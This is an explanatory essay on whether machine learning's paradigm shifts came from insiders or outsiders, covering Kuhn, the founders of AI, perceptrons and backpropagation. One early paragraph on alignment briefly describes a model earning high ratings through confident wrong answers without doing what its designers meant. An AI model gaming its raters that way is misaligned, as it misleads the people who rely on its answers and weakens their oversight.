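# Did machine learning's paradigm shifts come from insiders or outsiders?

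## What counts as a paradigm shift, and who counts as an outsider?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that improve from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote in advance. The field has changed direction several times since the 1950s. Physicists, psychologists, neuroscientists and statisticians can all claim some credit for those changes, as can people who spent their whole careers inside the field. Deciding who deserves the credit requires definitions of "paradigm shift" and "outsider", because people ordinarily use both terms loosely enough to support almost any answer.

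### Models, training and alignment

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a board position, into an output, such as a label, a next word or a score. Adjustable numbers called weights determine which output each input produces. Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, wrote an early example in the 1950s, a program that played checkers. According to *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* (Mitchell, 2026), the program scored a position by multiplying each of several features, such as the number of pieces on each side, by a weight and adding up the results. Samuel chose the features, and the program found the weights by playing against itself. After eight to ten hours, it could beat him.

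Most current models are neural networks, functions built from layers of simple units, where the weights are the strengths of the connections between units. A large network has billions of them. To find good values, researchers collect examples, each an input $x_i$ with the correct output $y_i$, and define a loss, a number that is large when the model's outputs are far from the correct ones. A common choice is the average squared difference,

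$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i; w) - y_i\big)^2$$

where $f$ is the model and $w$ stands for all its weights. Training usually starts from random weights and moves each one slightly in whichever direction lowers $L$, then repeats the step many thousands or millions of times. Other tasks call for other losses. A language model's loss, for instance, is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished model follows, and researchers often cannot say what it is.

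A model can reach a low loss by memorising its examples, so researchers test it on examples they held back from training. When many groups use the same task and the same score, they have a benchmark and can compare their methods. Machine learning adopted these practices late. Tom Dietterich, then a student, attended the first workshop on machine learning, at Carnegie Mellon University in 1980, and told Mitchell that the thirty or so people there gave "thirty completely different talks". Researchers at the time had no settled idea of a separate test set. They believed that each problem had one correct logical expression, and they were unhappy when a program produced a different one that fitted the training data equally well.

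Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. It is difficult partly because the loss is only a stand-in for what the designers want. If training rewards answers that people rate highly, the model gets better at earning high ratings. Usually that makes the answers better too, but a confident wrong answer can also earn a high rating, and a more capable model may have more ways to please the raters without doing what they meant.

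### Kuhn's paradigms

Thomas Kuhn, who left theoretical physics for the history of science, gave the word "paradigm" its present use. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) defined paradigms as recognised achievements that "for a time provide model problems and solutions to a community of practitioners". Newton's *Opticks* was one. Physicists who accepted it in the eighteenth century took light to be a stream of particles, so they looked for the pressure the particles should exert on solid bodies, which the early wave theorists had not done. Before Newton, optics had only competing schools, each of which built the subject from its own foundations and put about as much effort into arguing with the others as into studying light.

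Kuhn called research under a shared paradigm normal science and compared it to solving puzzles. The community assumes that each puzzle has a solution, so a failure to find one discredits the scientist, not the theory. Scientists lose confidence in the paradigm when a puzzle goes unsolved for long enough or blocks something important enough. Kuhn thought such a crisis ends when the old methods finally work, when the community shelves the problem for a later generation, or when a rival paradigm appears and a fight over it begins. If the rival wins, an incompatible new paradigm replaces the old one in whole or in part, which Kuhn called a scientific revolution.

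After a paradigm shift, a field has different problems and different standards for solving them. Before Lavoisier, chemists expected a theory to explain why metals resemble one another and why some substances are acidic. Lavoisier's chemistry eliminated the "principles" that had supplied those explanations, and for much of the nineteenth century chemists did not count their absence against a theory.

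In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn wrote that the inventors of a new paradigm have almost always been "either very young or very new to the field whose paradigm they change". He thought such people see sooner that the old rules no longer work because they have little prior practice to commit them to those rules. In a footnote he called the point about youth a cliché, said that a glance at lists of great contributions gave it "impressionistic confirmation", and added that it badly needed systematic investigation. He also described the inventor as "deeply immersed in crisis", so his newcomers know the field's problems closely and are not strangers to it.

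Later researchers have investigated the "very young" half. Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, reports a study by James Evans and colleagues of 12.5 million scholars who published between 1960 and 2020. Scientists early in their careers tended to write disruptive papers, which later authors cite without also citing the work the papers built on. Older scientists did more to connect areas that nobody had connected before. By contrast, Scientific American's *Age for Nobel-Winning Work Rises* describes an analysis of 525 science laureates from 1901 to 2008, which found that most of the laureates at the end of that period had done their prize-winning work after the age of 40. Both findings may be right, since the first study covers ordinary papers and the second covers a few hundred exceptional careers. Either way, youth is weak evidence that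 someone is an outsider, because a 26-year-old with a new doctorate from a field's leading laboratory is very young but about as much an insider as anyone can be.

### The threshold and the episodes

A paradigm shift in machine learning is best defined as a change in what most researchers in the field work on and in how they judge results. A popular new technique does not qualify if the field's questions and standards stay the same. This definition keeps Kuhn's emphasis on problems and standards but drops his requirement that the old and new paradigms be incompatible, because machine learning is partly engineering, and a method that loses favour may survive among a few researchers and return decades later. Kuhn was writing about natural sciences such as physics, chemistry and biology, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and he used "paradigm" in three senses. The broadest,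 the whole network of theory, values and goals that guides daily work, carries over best to machine learning. Mitchell uses the word in roughly this way when he calls the learning of symbolic descriptions, such as a logical description of an arch, the paradigm that dominated machine learning in the 1970s.

Kuhn suggested that a shift in which papers researchers cite might indicate a revolution. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) uses much the same idea. It examined ten discoveries that experts had nominated as breakthroughs and found that each drew citations away from the work it replaced. Across 41 million papers from 1965 to 2020, it also found that papers combining more distant fields tended to be less disruptive. That is some evidence against the view that imported ideas overturn fields, though an average over millions of papers is weak evidence about the rare ones that transform a field.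 Citations also miss half of the definition, because they record what researchers read and build on but not how they judge it. Deciding whether a shift occurred therefore still requires a historian's judgement.

Ten episodes cross the threshold or come near it.

| Episode | Approximate date | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Founding of artificial intelligence | 1956 | A research programme, with a name, for building machines that reason |
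| Backpropagation | 1970s to 1986 | An efficient method for computing how each weight in a network affects its error |
| Energy-based models | 1982 to 1985 | Models that give each configuration a number, its energy, and treat low-energy configurations as likely |
| Reinforcement learning | 1980s | A theory of learning which actions to take from rewards received |
| Convolutional networks | 1980 to 1989 | Neural networks that look for the same small patterns at every position in an image |
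| The statistical turn | 1990s | Probability theory as the field's main language, and error on unseen data as its main measure |
| The neural network revival | 2006 to 2012 | Success with networks of many layers, after years in which most researchers avoided them |
| The transformer | 2017 | A network design in which the representation of each word can draw directly on those of other words |
| Scaling laws | about 2020 | Formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data or its training computation |
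| Reasoning models | 2024 | Language models trained to work through long intermediate steps before they answer |

Energy-based models are the most doubtful entry in the table. They probably never occupied most researchers at any one time, but they belong there because they were part of how neural networks came back.

### Five tests for an outsider

People who argue for outsiders tend to define the word broadly. Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur*, a magazine essay arguing that outsiders make the greatest breakthroughs, includes people from another discipline, people who work outside established institutions, and people too early in their careers to be part of the senior establishment. Einstein qualifies because he was a patent examiner in 1905, although he had studied physics. With a definition this broad, most breakthroughs will involve an outsider. The essay also looks at 18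 winners of major computing and neuroscience prizes whose citations connect AI with brain science, and finds that 14 had at least partly interdisciplinary training. But it chose those 18 because their work joined two fields, so a high proportion is expected.

*The Social Abduction of Science* (2021) is stricter. It defines a field's insiders by their advanced degrees, the departments that employ them and the journals in which they regularly publish, and notes that every insider in one field is an outsider in others. Two more tests are needed, because a person can have the right degree and job but still work with ideas from outside the field, or be seen by its leading figures as wasting their time. The five tests should be kept separate partly because they correspond to different explanations of why outsiders might succeed.

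Training is the field of a person's highest degree. If newcomers succeed because nobody taught them the field's rules, as Kuhn supposed, this is the test of outsider status that should matter. But it treats all degrees from other fields alike, although a move from chemistry to biochemistry is much shorter than one from history to physics. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), a study of doctoral admissions, addresses this by measuring how far apart an applicant's old and new fields are, as well as whether they differ. (The average change of field lowered applicants' probability of admission by 0.80 percentage points, against a baseline of 15.0%.) The test is also of little use for the founders of a new field. In 1956 no university gave a doctorate in computer science or artificial intelligence, so everyone who founded the subject was an outsider by training.

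A person's post is their employer or department when they did the work. *Adapting to LLMs* (2025), which reviews research on insiders and outsiders, cites organisational inertia as one explanation for the advantage of outsiders, because established institutions have commitments that make radical work hard. A post is inside if the group works on machine learning, whatever the kind of institution, so a researcher in a telephone company's machine learning laboratory holds an inside post.

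Venue covers where the work appeared and who took it up. These can differ, since a physics journal may publish a result that machine learning researchers adopt, or one that only physicists read for ten years. Reviewers are the main obstacle for work that crosses fields. According to Works in Progress, interdisciplinary papers take around 30 percent longer to get through peer review.

Idea refers to the field the central formalism came from, regardless of who brought it. A machine learning researcher with impeccable credentials who borrows an equation from thermodynamics is an outsider by this test alone. The best-known evidence that distance helps comes from *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, which analysed 166 science challenges put to more than 12,000 scientists and found that solvers were more likely to win the further their expertise lay from the problem's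 field. Works in Progress describes what appears to be the same set of problems, which companies had posted online, and gives the example of a concrete engineer who solved an oil contamination problem using vibration methods from construction. But the study concerns people's expertise more than formalisms, and the companies had already stated each problem and could recognise a solution. A field that needs a new paradigm often has neither a stated problem nor a way to recognise a solution.

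Standing is whether the field's leading figures respected the approach. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, whom *Adapting to LLMs* cites, argued that people who hold little capital in a field's dominant groups are more likely to challenge its norms. There is some evidence that leading figures keep ideas out. *The Social Abduction of Science* describes research in which the death of a star scientist was followed by highly cited work from people new to the subfield. Standing is the easiest of the five to get wrong, because much of the testimony about who scorned whom comes from people who turned out to be right, and their stories are more impressive if they were scorned.

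The tests can give conflicting results for the same person, as an invented case shows. Ines Haddow earns a doctorate in statistical physics, then takes a job in a computer science department, where she spends six years on a method for training neural networks. Her central equation comes from the theory of magnetic materials. She presents the method at the main machine learning conference, and other machine learning researchers adopt it, though for most of those six years the leading people in the field had told her that neural networks were a dead end. She is an outsider by training, idea and standing, and an insider by post and venue. A writer could therefore use her case to argue either that physicists transformed machine learning or that breakthroughs come from computer science departments.

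Haddow is a convert, someone trained in another field who joined machine learning before making their contribution. If her doctorate had been in machine learning and the rest of her life had gone the same way, she would be a marginalised insider, a trained and employed member of the field whose approach most of its leading figures rejected. The difference matters to universities, which should hire across departments if they want more converts and protect unfashionable research by people they already employ if they want to help marginalised insiders.

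People who work on alignment ask about outsiders because they have to decide whom to recruit. Many of them call their subject "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that, like optics before Newton, it has several schools, no common list of problems and no agreement on what would count as progress. They have limited money and, many of them believe, limited time. If new paradigms in machine learning usually came from outside the field, it would make sense to recruit mathematicians, philosophers or biologists and let them start again from the foundations. If they came mostly from people who had spent years building and training models, it would make more sense to persuade experienced machine learning researchers to change topic. Supporters of each approach appeal to the history, often citing the same people.

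## From which fields did the founders of artificial intelligence come?

The history starts in 1943, before artificial intelligence had a name, with Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. McCulloch was a psychiatrist at the University of Illinois. Pitts, a 20-year-old with no degree, had taught himself mathematical logic and was attached to the University of Chicago. McCulloch had thought for years that a nerve cell resembles a proposition, because at any moment it either fires or stays silent, as a statement is either true or false. Pitts knew the logic that could make the comparison exact. McCulloch and Pitts (1943) published the result, *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, in a journal of mathematical biophysics.

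McCulloch and Pitts's neuron is much simpler than a real one. It has a threshold and two kinds of incoming connection, excitatory and inhibitory. It fires if, one time step earlier, enough of its excitatory inputs fired to reach the threshold and none of its inhibitory inputs fired. With two excitatory inputs, it computes "and" if the threshold is 2 and "or" if the threshold is 1. McCulloch and Pitts proved that any network of these neurons without loops computes some logical expression about which inputs fired and when. They also proved the converse, that a network exists for any such expression, provided the expression is false when no inputs fire.

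They illustrated the method with an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin only for a moment, but cold if it stays there. In their network, the neuron for heat fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago and was silent two steps ago.

The mathematician John von Neumann took the proof to mean that a finite network can do anything that can be described completely and unambiguously in words. In 1945 he borrowed the paper's notation for his first description of a stored-program computer (Olazaran 1991, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*). But the connections in these networks never change. McCulloch and Pitts knew that real nervous systems learn, but they argued only that any network that learns has an equivalent with fixed connections, and they gave no rule by which a network could improve.

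A psychologist proposed one. Donald Hebb, a Canadian with a doctorate from Harvard, suggested in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949) that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. Hebb stated this in words, as a speculation about brains. Researchers now usually write it as

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, x_i x_j$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the activities of the two cells, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection and $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning. Nothing in the rule depends on whether the network's answer was right.

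Both ideas circulated within cybernetics, which the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener defined as the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Wiener had worked on anti-aircraft guns during the war. The members of cybernetics included engineers, physiologists and social scientists, who held conferences and worked on a shared problem, the relation between brains and machines.

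Marvin Minsky was a graduate student in mathematics in the summer of 1951, when he and Dean Edmonds, a physics student, built a learning machine at Harvard from about 300 vacuum tubes. They wired much of it at random. It stored what it learned in the positions of forty control knobs, which motors turned through electric clutches. When Minsky rewarded the machine, it strengthened the connections it had just used, and when he punished it, it weakened them. It learned some things, but he concluded that a useful version would need far more neurons than he could afford. He still wrote his doctoral thesis in mathematics at Princeton on neural networks.

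### Dartmouth and the Logic Theorist

In August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten men to spend two months at Dartmouth College studying what they called artificial intelligence. They based *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) on the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Its seven topics included programming a computer to use language, self-improvement and, third on the list, "Neuron Nets", where they credited McCulloch and Pitts, among others, with partial results.

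Three of the four signatories were mathematicians. John McCarthy was an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth, with a doctorate from Princeton. Claude Shannon, who had a doctorate in mathematics from MIT, worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories and had founded information theory. Minsky was by then a junior fellow in mathematics and neurology at Harvard. The fourth, Nathaniel Rochester, was an engineer at IBM who had worked on radar for seven years and then on computers for seven more. He had also simulated networks of nerve cells to test ideas from neurophysiology, so he and Minsky had both worked on neural networks before the four named the field.

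Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had not signed the Dartmouth proposal, brought the only working program there with much claim to intelligence. Simon had a doctorate in political science and taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, where he studied how people in organisations make decisions. Newell had studied physics, had not yet finished his doctorate, and worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that served the US Air Force. They wrote the program, the Logic Theorist, with Cliff Shaw, a RAND programmer. It searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic.

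The program worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove. It first looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem that it could turn into the target by substituting one expression for another. If that failed, it looked for a known result of the form "A implies B", where B was the target, and tried to prove A. It could also link two implications through a shared middle term. These rules of thumb, which people also use, kept the program from trying every possible proof. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, it also found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85. Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* recounts that Newell, Simon and Shaw submitted a short article on the work to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, with the Logic Theorist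 as a co-author, and that the journal rejected it.

Logicians had reason to be unimpressed by Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist. They already had a mechanical way to check whether a formula in propositional logic is true, and within a few years the logician Hao Wang used established methods to write a program that proved some 200 theorems from *Principia Mathematica* in minutes. But Newell and Simon wanted a program that solved problems the way a person might. Whether the Logic Theorist was the first AI program is open to dispute, since Arthur Samuel's checkers player is older.

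### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt took his doctorate in psychology at Cornell in 1956 and went to work at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, with funding from the US Navy. He published his theory, *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958), in *Psychological Review*. He dismissed many earlier brain models, including those of Minsky and of McCulloch and Pitts, as "logical contrivances for performing particular algorithms". He thought the brain's fine wiring was largely random, so he used probability theory instead of logic. He took his assumptions about learning mainly from Hebb and from Friedrich Hayek, an economist who had also written a book on perception.

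A perceptron has three kinds of unit. Sensory units form a retina that registers a pattern. Each association unit receives fixed, usually random connections from some of the sensory units, and fires if the sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. Response units add up the signals from the association units and give the answer. Only the connections into the response units change with training. Rosenblatt's group built a machine, the Mark 1, with 400 sensory units, 512 association units and eight response units. It used electric motors to turn the dials that held its weights.

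The 1958 article strengthened units that had been active, much as Hebb's rule does. The procedure that people now call the perceptron rule, which corrects errors, followed in 1960. For a response unit with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, the output $o$ is 1 if

$$w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 \ge 0$$

and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_0$ plays the part of the threshold, and its input $x_0$ is always 1. After each example, the trainer compares $o$ with the correct answer $t$ and changes every weight by

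$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(t - o)\,x_i$$

If the unit answers correctly, its weights stay the same. If it stays silent when it should have fired, the weights on its active inputs increase, and if it fires when it shouldn't have, they decrease.

In the "or" task, the point (0,0) should give 0, and (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) should give 1. If all weights start at zero, $\eta = 1$, and the unit goes through the points repeatedly in that order, it makes five mistakes.

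| Pass | Point | Sum | Output | Correct | New weights $(w_0, w_1, w_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | (−1, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (0,1) | −1 | 0 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | (−1, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (1,0) | −1 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1, 1) |
| 3 | (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | (−1, 1, 1) |

From then on it gets all four right, because it fires whenever $x_1 + x_2$ is at least 1. Rosenblatt proved that if some set of weights solves the problem, the rule finds a solution after finitely many corrections, whatever the starting weights, as long as every example keeps reappearing.

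The condition matters, as we can see by changing the correct answer for (1,1) to 0. The task is then "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one input is on. Now $w_0$ must be negative so that the unit stays off at (0,0), while $w_0 + w_1$ and $w_0 + w_2$ must both be at least zero. Adding these two sums gives $2w_0 + w_1 + w_2 \ge 0$, so $w_0 + w_1 + w_2 \ge -w_0$, which is positive. Any weights that give the right answers for the other three inputs therefore make the unit fire at (1,1). Adding a unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem if it fires only when both inputs are on and strongly inhibits the output, but the perceptron rule cannot train the connections into that unit.

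### What *Perceptrons* proved

The Navy announced the perceptron at a press conference in July 1958. A version simulated on an IBM computer had learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of a field, and was correct 97 times out of 100. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine that would walk, talk and "be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt complained about the coverage, but some of the predictions were his own. Researchers who preferred to program intelligence as rules operating on symbols, the approach now called symbolic AI, were scornful of the perceptron. Minsky, who had attended the same high school as Rosenblatt, argued with him at conferences. In about 1963, Minsky and Seymour Papert, a South African mathematician who had studied children's learning with Jean Piaget, set out to establish what perceptrons could not do. They published their book,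 *Perceptrons*, in 1969.

Minsky and Papert's results concern how much of the retina a single association unit must take input from. They proved that to compute parity (whether the number of active points is odd or even), at least one unit must take input from every point. To compute connectedness (whether a figure is all one piece), some unit must take input from a number of points that grows without limit as the retina grows. In both cases, the perceptron loses its appeal as a machine that combines many small, local observations.

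A simplified version of their argument about connectedness covers perceptrons whose association units each take input from only a small circular area. It uses four long figures that differ only at their two ends. The first is in two pieces. Changing just one end, left or right, joins them, but changing both leaves the figure in two pieces. If the figures are long enough, no unit takes input from both ends. Each change alone must raise the total enough for the perceptron to output "connected". Making both changes raises the total further, so the perceptron wrongly outputs "connected". This is the exclusive-or problem again, with the two ends as inputs.

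The theorems do not cover networks in which the earlier connections also learn. Minsky and Papert judged, only by intuition, that the extension to such networks would lead nowhere, but a practical way to train these hidden layers appeared later. Not everyone agreed that parity and connectedness were fair tests. Minsky and Papert pointed out in the book that an ordinary computer program solves both problems easily. Perceptron researchers replied that people also cannot see at a glance whether the number of dots in a scatter is odd or even, and have to count.

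Many people later remembered *Perceptrons* as a proof that neural networks were a dead end. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argued that this official version emerged because symbolic AI had become an established discipline, with money and authority to protect. As evidence, his earlier thesis reports that Minsky told him he and Papert worked out the theory in the mid-1960s, when neural network groups were trying to get money for bigger machines. Papert (1988) admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research. The US Department of Defense supplied about 75% of American AI funding in the decade from 1964, much of it to a few centres of symbolic research.

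Olazaran belongs to a school of sociology which holds that evidence alone never settles a scientific dispute, so he was likely to find that rhetoric and funding had shaped any controversy he studied. He also interviewed the neural network researchers in 1989, when their subject was fashionable again and they could describe themselves as wronged. The statements by Minsky and Papert are harder to discount, since neither had any reason to invent that motive. But Olazaran's own chronology weakens the idea that the book killed the field. The groups at Stanford University and the Stanford Research Institute had failed to train networks of several layers and were moving to other work by the mid-1960s, years before the book appeared. Minsky's objections had been circulating since the late 1950s and probably did some of the damage, but researchers also faced a real technical obstacle.

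### Outside of what?

| Figure | Highest degree | Post | Time on the problem before the result | Where published | Source of the central idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCulloch | Medicine | Psychiatry, University of Illinois | Many years | *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics* | Logic |
| Pitts | None | University of Chicago | A few years | The same | Logic |
| Hebb | Psychology | Psychology, McGill University | About five years | Book | Psychology and physiology |
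| Simon | Political science | Carnegie Institute of Technology | About a year on programs, over ten on human decisions | RAND report, then an engineering journal | Logic and human problem solving |
| Newell | Physics (bachelor's degree) | RAND | About a year | The same | The same |
| Rosenblatt | Psychology | Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory | About two years | *Psychological Review* | Psychology and probability theory |
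| Minsky | Mathematics | MIT | 18 years, to *Perceptrons* | Book | Mathematics |

The degrees in the second column are weak evidence that outsiders founded artificial intelligence, since no university yet taught the subject. But a founder could still have been an outsider, because researchers in several fields were already working on the problem.

Cybernetics was the existing field closest to artificial intelligence. McCarthy, Minsky, McCulloch and Rosenblatt all contributed papers to a 1958 conference on the mechanisation of thought at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. McCulloch and Pitts were insiders in cybernetics, which their paper had helped to create, and Minsky had been working on its central question since 1951. McCarthy chose a new name partly to get away from cybernetics. According to an encyclopaedia article, *Dartmouth workshop*, he wanted to avoid having to accept Wiener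 as a guru or argue with him. Papert later retold the standard history as a fairy tale in which cybernetics had two daughters, one natural and one artificial. On that account, artificial intelligence began more as a split within an existing field than as the work of outsiders.

Simon is a better example of an outsider. He came from political science, and his interest in how people reach decisions shaped the program he wrote with Newell. Rosenblatt came from psychology, but statisticians already had the problem he set the perceptron, which was to sort cases into classes based on examples. In 1936, Ronald Fisher had published a method for drawing a linear boundary between species of iris. Rosenblatt's learning rule was new, though, and by training he was an outsider to both statistics and engineering.

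Rosenblatt lost standing among AI researchers while he was still working on perceptrons. In 1958 he shared a conference programme with Minsky and McCarthy. Five years later, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left his field out of *Computers and Thought*, the first major collection of papers on artificial intelligence. They excluded neural networks on the ground that progress there was "barely discernible".

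## Did backpropagation come from psychology?

Neural network researchers in the 1960s could not train hidden layers (those between the input and the output) because the perceptron rule requires the correct value for each unit, which is unknown for hidden units. In a 1962 book, Rosenblatt passed error signals back from the output units to the hidden ones, but he chose the signals by rules of thumb. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, electrical engineers at Stanford, also tried and failed. Widrow later blamed their units' abrupt switch from off to on.

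Most researchers learned of backpropagation in 1986, from a paper whose first author, David Rumelhart, was a psychologist. But engineers had used much the same calculation to plan flight paths since about 1960, so it isn't obvious what psychology contributed.

### One update by hand

The smallest network with a hidden layer has one input $x$, one hidden unit with output $h$, one output $y$ and two weights, $w$ and $v$:

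$$h = \sigma(wx), \qquad y = vh, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and its slope is $h(1-h)$. Rosenblatt's and Widrow's units instead jumped from off to on. The slope of such a jump is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite, so it can't be used to work out which way to move a weight.

If the correct answer is $t$, the error is $E = \frac{1}{2}(t-y)^2$. The weight $w$ affects $E$ only by changing $h$, which changes $y$, so the chain rule of calculus gives its effect as a product of three rates:

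$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial w} = -(t-y)\cdot v\cdot h(1-h)\,x$$

The weight $v$ is one step nearer the output, and its effect is $-(t-y)h$. Each weight then moves in the direction opposite to its effect, at the learning speed $\eta$. The arithmetic is tidier if each unit has an error signal $\delta$:

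$$\delta_y = t-y, \qquad \delta_h = \delta_y\, v\, h(1-h)$$

$$\Delta v = \eta\,\delta_y\,h, \qquad \Delta w = \eta\,\delta_h\,x$$

Both updates have the same form as the perceptron rule. For the hidden unit, $\delta_h$ replaces the comparison with a right answer.

Suppose $x = 2$, $t = 1$, $w = 0$, $v = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$. The hidden unit outputs $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, so $y = 0.5$ and the error is 0.125. Then $\delta_y = 0.5$ and $\delta_h = 0.5 \times 1 \times 0.25 = 0.125$. The weight $w$ changes by $0.5 \times 0.125 \times 2 = 0.125$, and $v$ changes by $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.125$. With $w = 0.125$ and $v = 1.125$, the network outputs about 0.632, and the error falls to about 0.068.

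The method is cheap because $\delta_h$ reuses $\delta_y$, which the update of $v$ already needed. In a larger network, hidden unit $j$ sends its output to several units $k$, and its signal is

$$\delta_j = h_j(1-h_j)\sum_k w_{kj}\,\delta_k$$

The backward pass computes each layer's signals directly from those of the layer above. The computation this saves grows quickly with depth. In a network with five hidden layers of 100 units, a weight leading into the first hidden layer affects a single output by 100 million different routes. The backward pass doesn't have to trace them separately, because each unit's signal already combines the effects of all the routes above it. The whole pass takes about as much computation as running the network forwards once. The obvious alternative is to nudge each weight in turn and rerun the network to measure the effect. For NETtalk, a network that the neuroscientist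 Terrence Sejnowski trained in the 1980s to pronounce English text, this would have taken 18,629 extra runs for every update, one for each weight.

### Flight paths, rounding errors and Freud

In 1960, Henry Kelley, an aeronautical engineer at Grumman Aircraft, published a method for finding the best flight path, and Arthur Bryson, a control theorist at Harvard, published a similar one in 1961. An aircraft's position and speed depend on its position and speed a moment earlier and on how the pilot sets the controls. To find the best settings, the engineer works backwards from the end of the flight, calculating how much a small change at each moment would alter the final result. The moments correspond to the layers of a neural network, and the control settings to its weights. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has long campaigned for earlier inventors to get credit, traces backpropagation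 to this work in *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014). In another essay, *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, he credits Stuart Dreyfus, then at RAND, with deriving the method from the chain rule alone in 1962.

Seppo Linnainmaa described the modern form of backpropagation in his 1970 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki. A computer rounds the result of each operation, and he wanted to know how much each rounding error affected the final answer. His procedure, which he supplied with a FORTRAN program, works backwards through the list of operations and applies to any calculation made of simple steps, including a neural network. But the thesis was in Finnish and about rounding, and hardly anyone cited it for forty years.

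Paul Werbos did have neural networks in mind. He had studied economics before starting a doctorate at Harvard, and by his own account he got the idea for backpropagation from Freud. Freud had proposed that if A leads to B in the mind, an emotional charge on B flows back to A in proportion to the strength of the link. Werbos turned the charge into a derivative. In a 1993 interview, he recalled that his committee at first doubted that the method worked and later thought it too simple for a thesis. One doubter was Yu-Chi Ho, whose 1969 textbook with Bryson contained the control engineers' version of the method. Werbos also asked for support from Minsky, who refused on the grounds that every biologist knew a neuron either fires or doesn't.

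Karl Deutsch, a political scientist, gave Werbos the application he needed. Deutsch had a theory of nationalism that, as Werbos remembered it, ten graduate students had failed to fit to data. The standard statistical procedure ran too slowly, so Werbos used his own method, and in 1974 he received his doctorate for *Beyond Regression: New Tools for Prediction and Analysis in the Behavioral Sciences*. Werbos told this story about twenty years later, after other people had become famous for the same idea, and he may have embellished some of it. But Laveen Kanal, a specialist in pattern recognition, has confirmed that Werbos gave him a copy of the dissertation in 1975 and that it got buried under other papers on his desk. Schmidhuber credits a 1982 paper by Werbos with the first published application of the method to neural networks.

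The Soviet researcher Alexander Galushkin also has a claim to backpropagation. According to *Why the backpropagation algorithm became the "ignition button" of the modern AI revolution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, his 1974 book on pattern recognition derived the derivatives for a network with any number of layers, working backwards from the output, and gave examples with two and three layers. The claim is plausible, and the post describes the book's chapters in enough detail for a Russian reader to check, but its only listed source is the book itself. It also treats 28 February 1974, when the manuscript went to the printers, as the publication date, and wrongly argues that a six-month lead over Werbos rules out independent discovery. Linnainmaa's thesis was four years older than either. Even if the claim is right, the post acknowledges that Western researchers knew nothing of Galushkin's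 book.

### What the psychologists wanted

Rumelhart had a doctorate in psychology from Stanford and taught at the University of California, San Diego. In the 1970s, most psychologists who modeled thinking followed symbolic AI. Rumelhart had built such models himself but became dissatisfied with them because they handled context badly. For example, people can see the same three lines as one letter in one word and as a different letter in another, according to an account of his work by the Golden Goose Award, an American prize for publicly funded research. A program that identifies each letter before it looks up the word cannot read the lines both ways.

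James McClelland, an experimental psychologist who joined the university in 1974, had the same complaint. Together they built a network in which units for letters and units for words influenced one another, and its results resembled those of experiments with human readers. McClelland was trying to explain perception, and he said in Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024), "I was never thinking about building an AI."

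Most of the money also came from people interested in the mind. The National Science Foundation gave Rumelhart and McClelland grants for the work on letters. The psychologist Don Norman used Sloan Foundation money to assemble a group of young scientists from several disciplines, which brought Geoffrey Hinton to San Diego. The System Development Foundation, a private body, and the US Office of Naval Research supported the research on backpropagation itself, the Navy through a contract under its personnel and training programmes.

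Hinton had a doctorate in artificial intelligence from Edinburgh. His supervisor there, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had given up neural networks for symbolic AI shortly after Hinton arrived. Hinton told Galanos (2024) that many of his meetings with Longuet-Higgins were shouting matches, and that he kept promising to switch to symbolic AI if he couldn't make neural networks work in another six months. He came to San Diego's psychology department as a visiting scholar in 1978 and returned in 1982. There he proposed that a word or letter should be represented by a pattern of activity across many units instead of by a single unit. The group, by then called the Parallel Distributed Processing group, included physicists, neurobiologists and mathematicians as well as psychologists. Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, came to its meetings.

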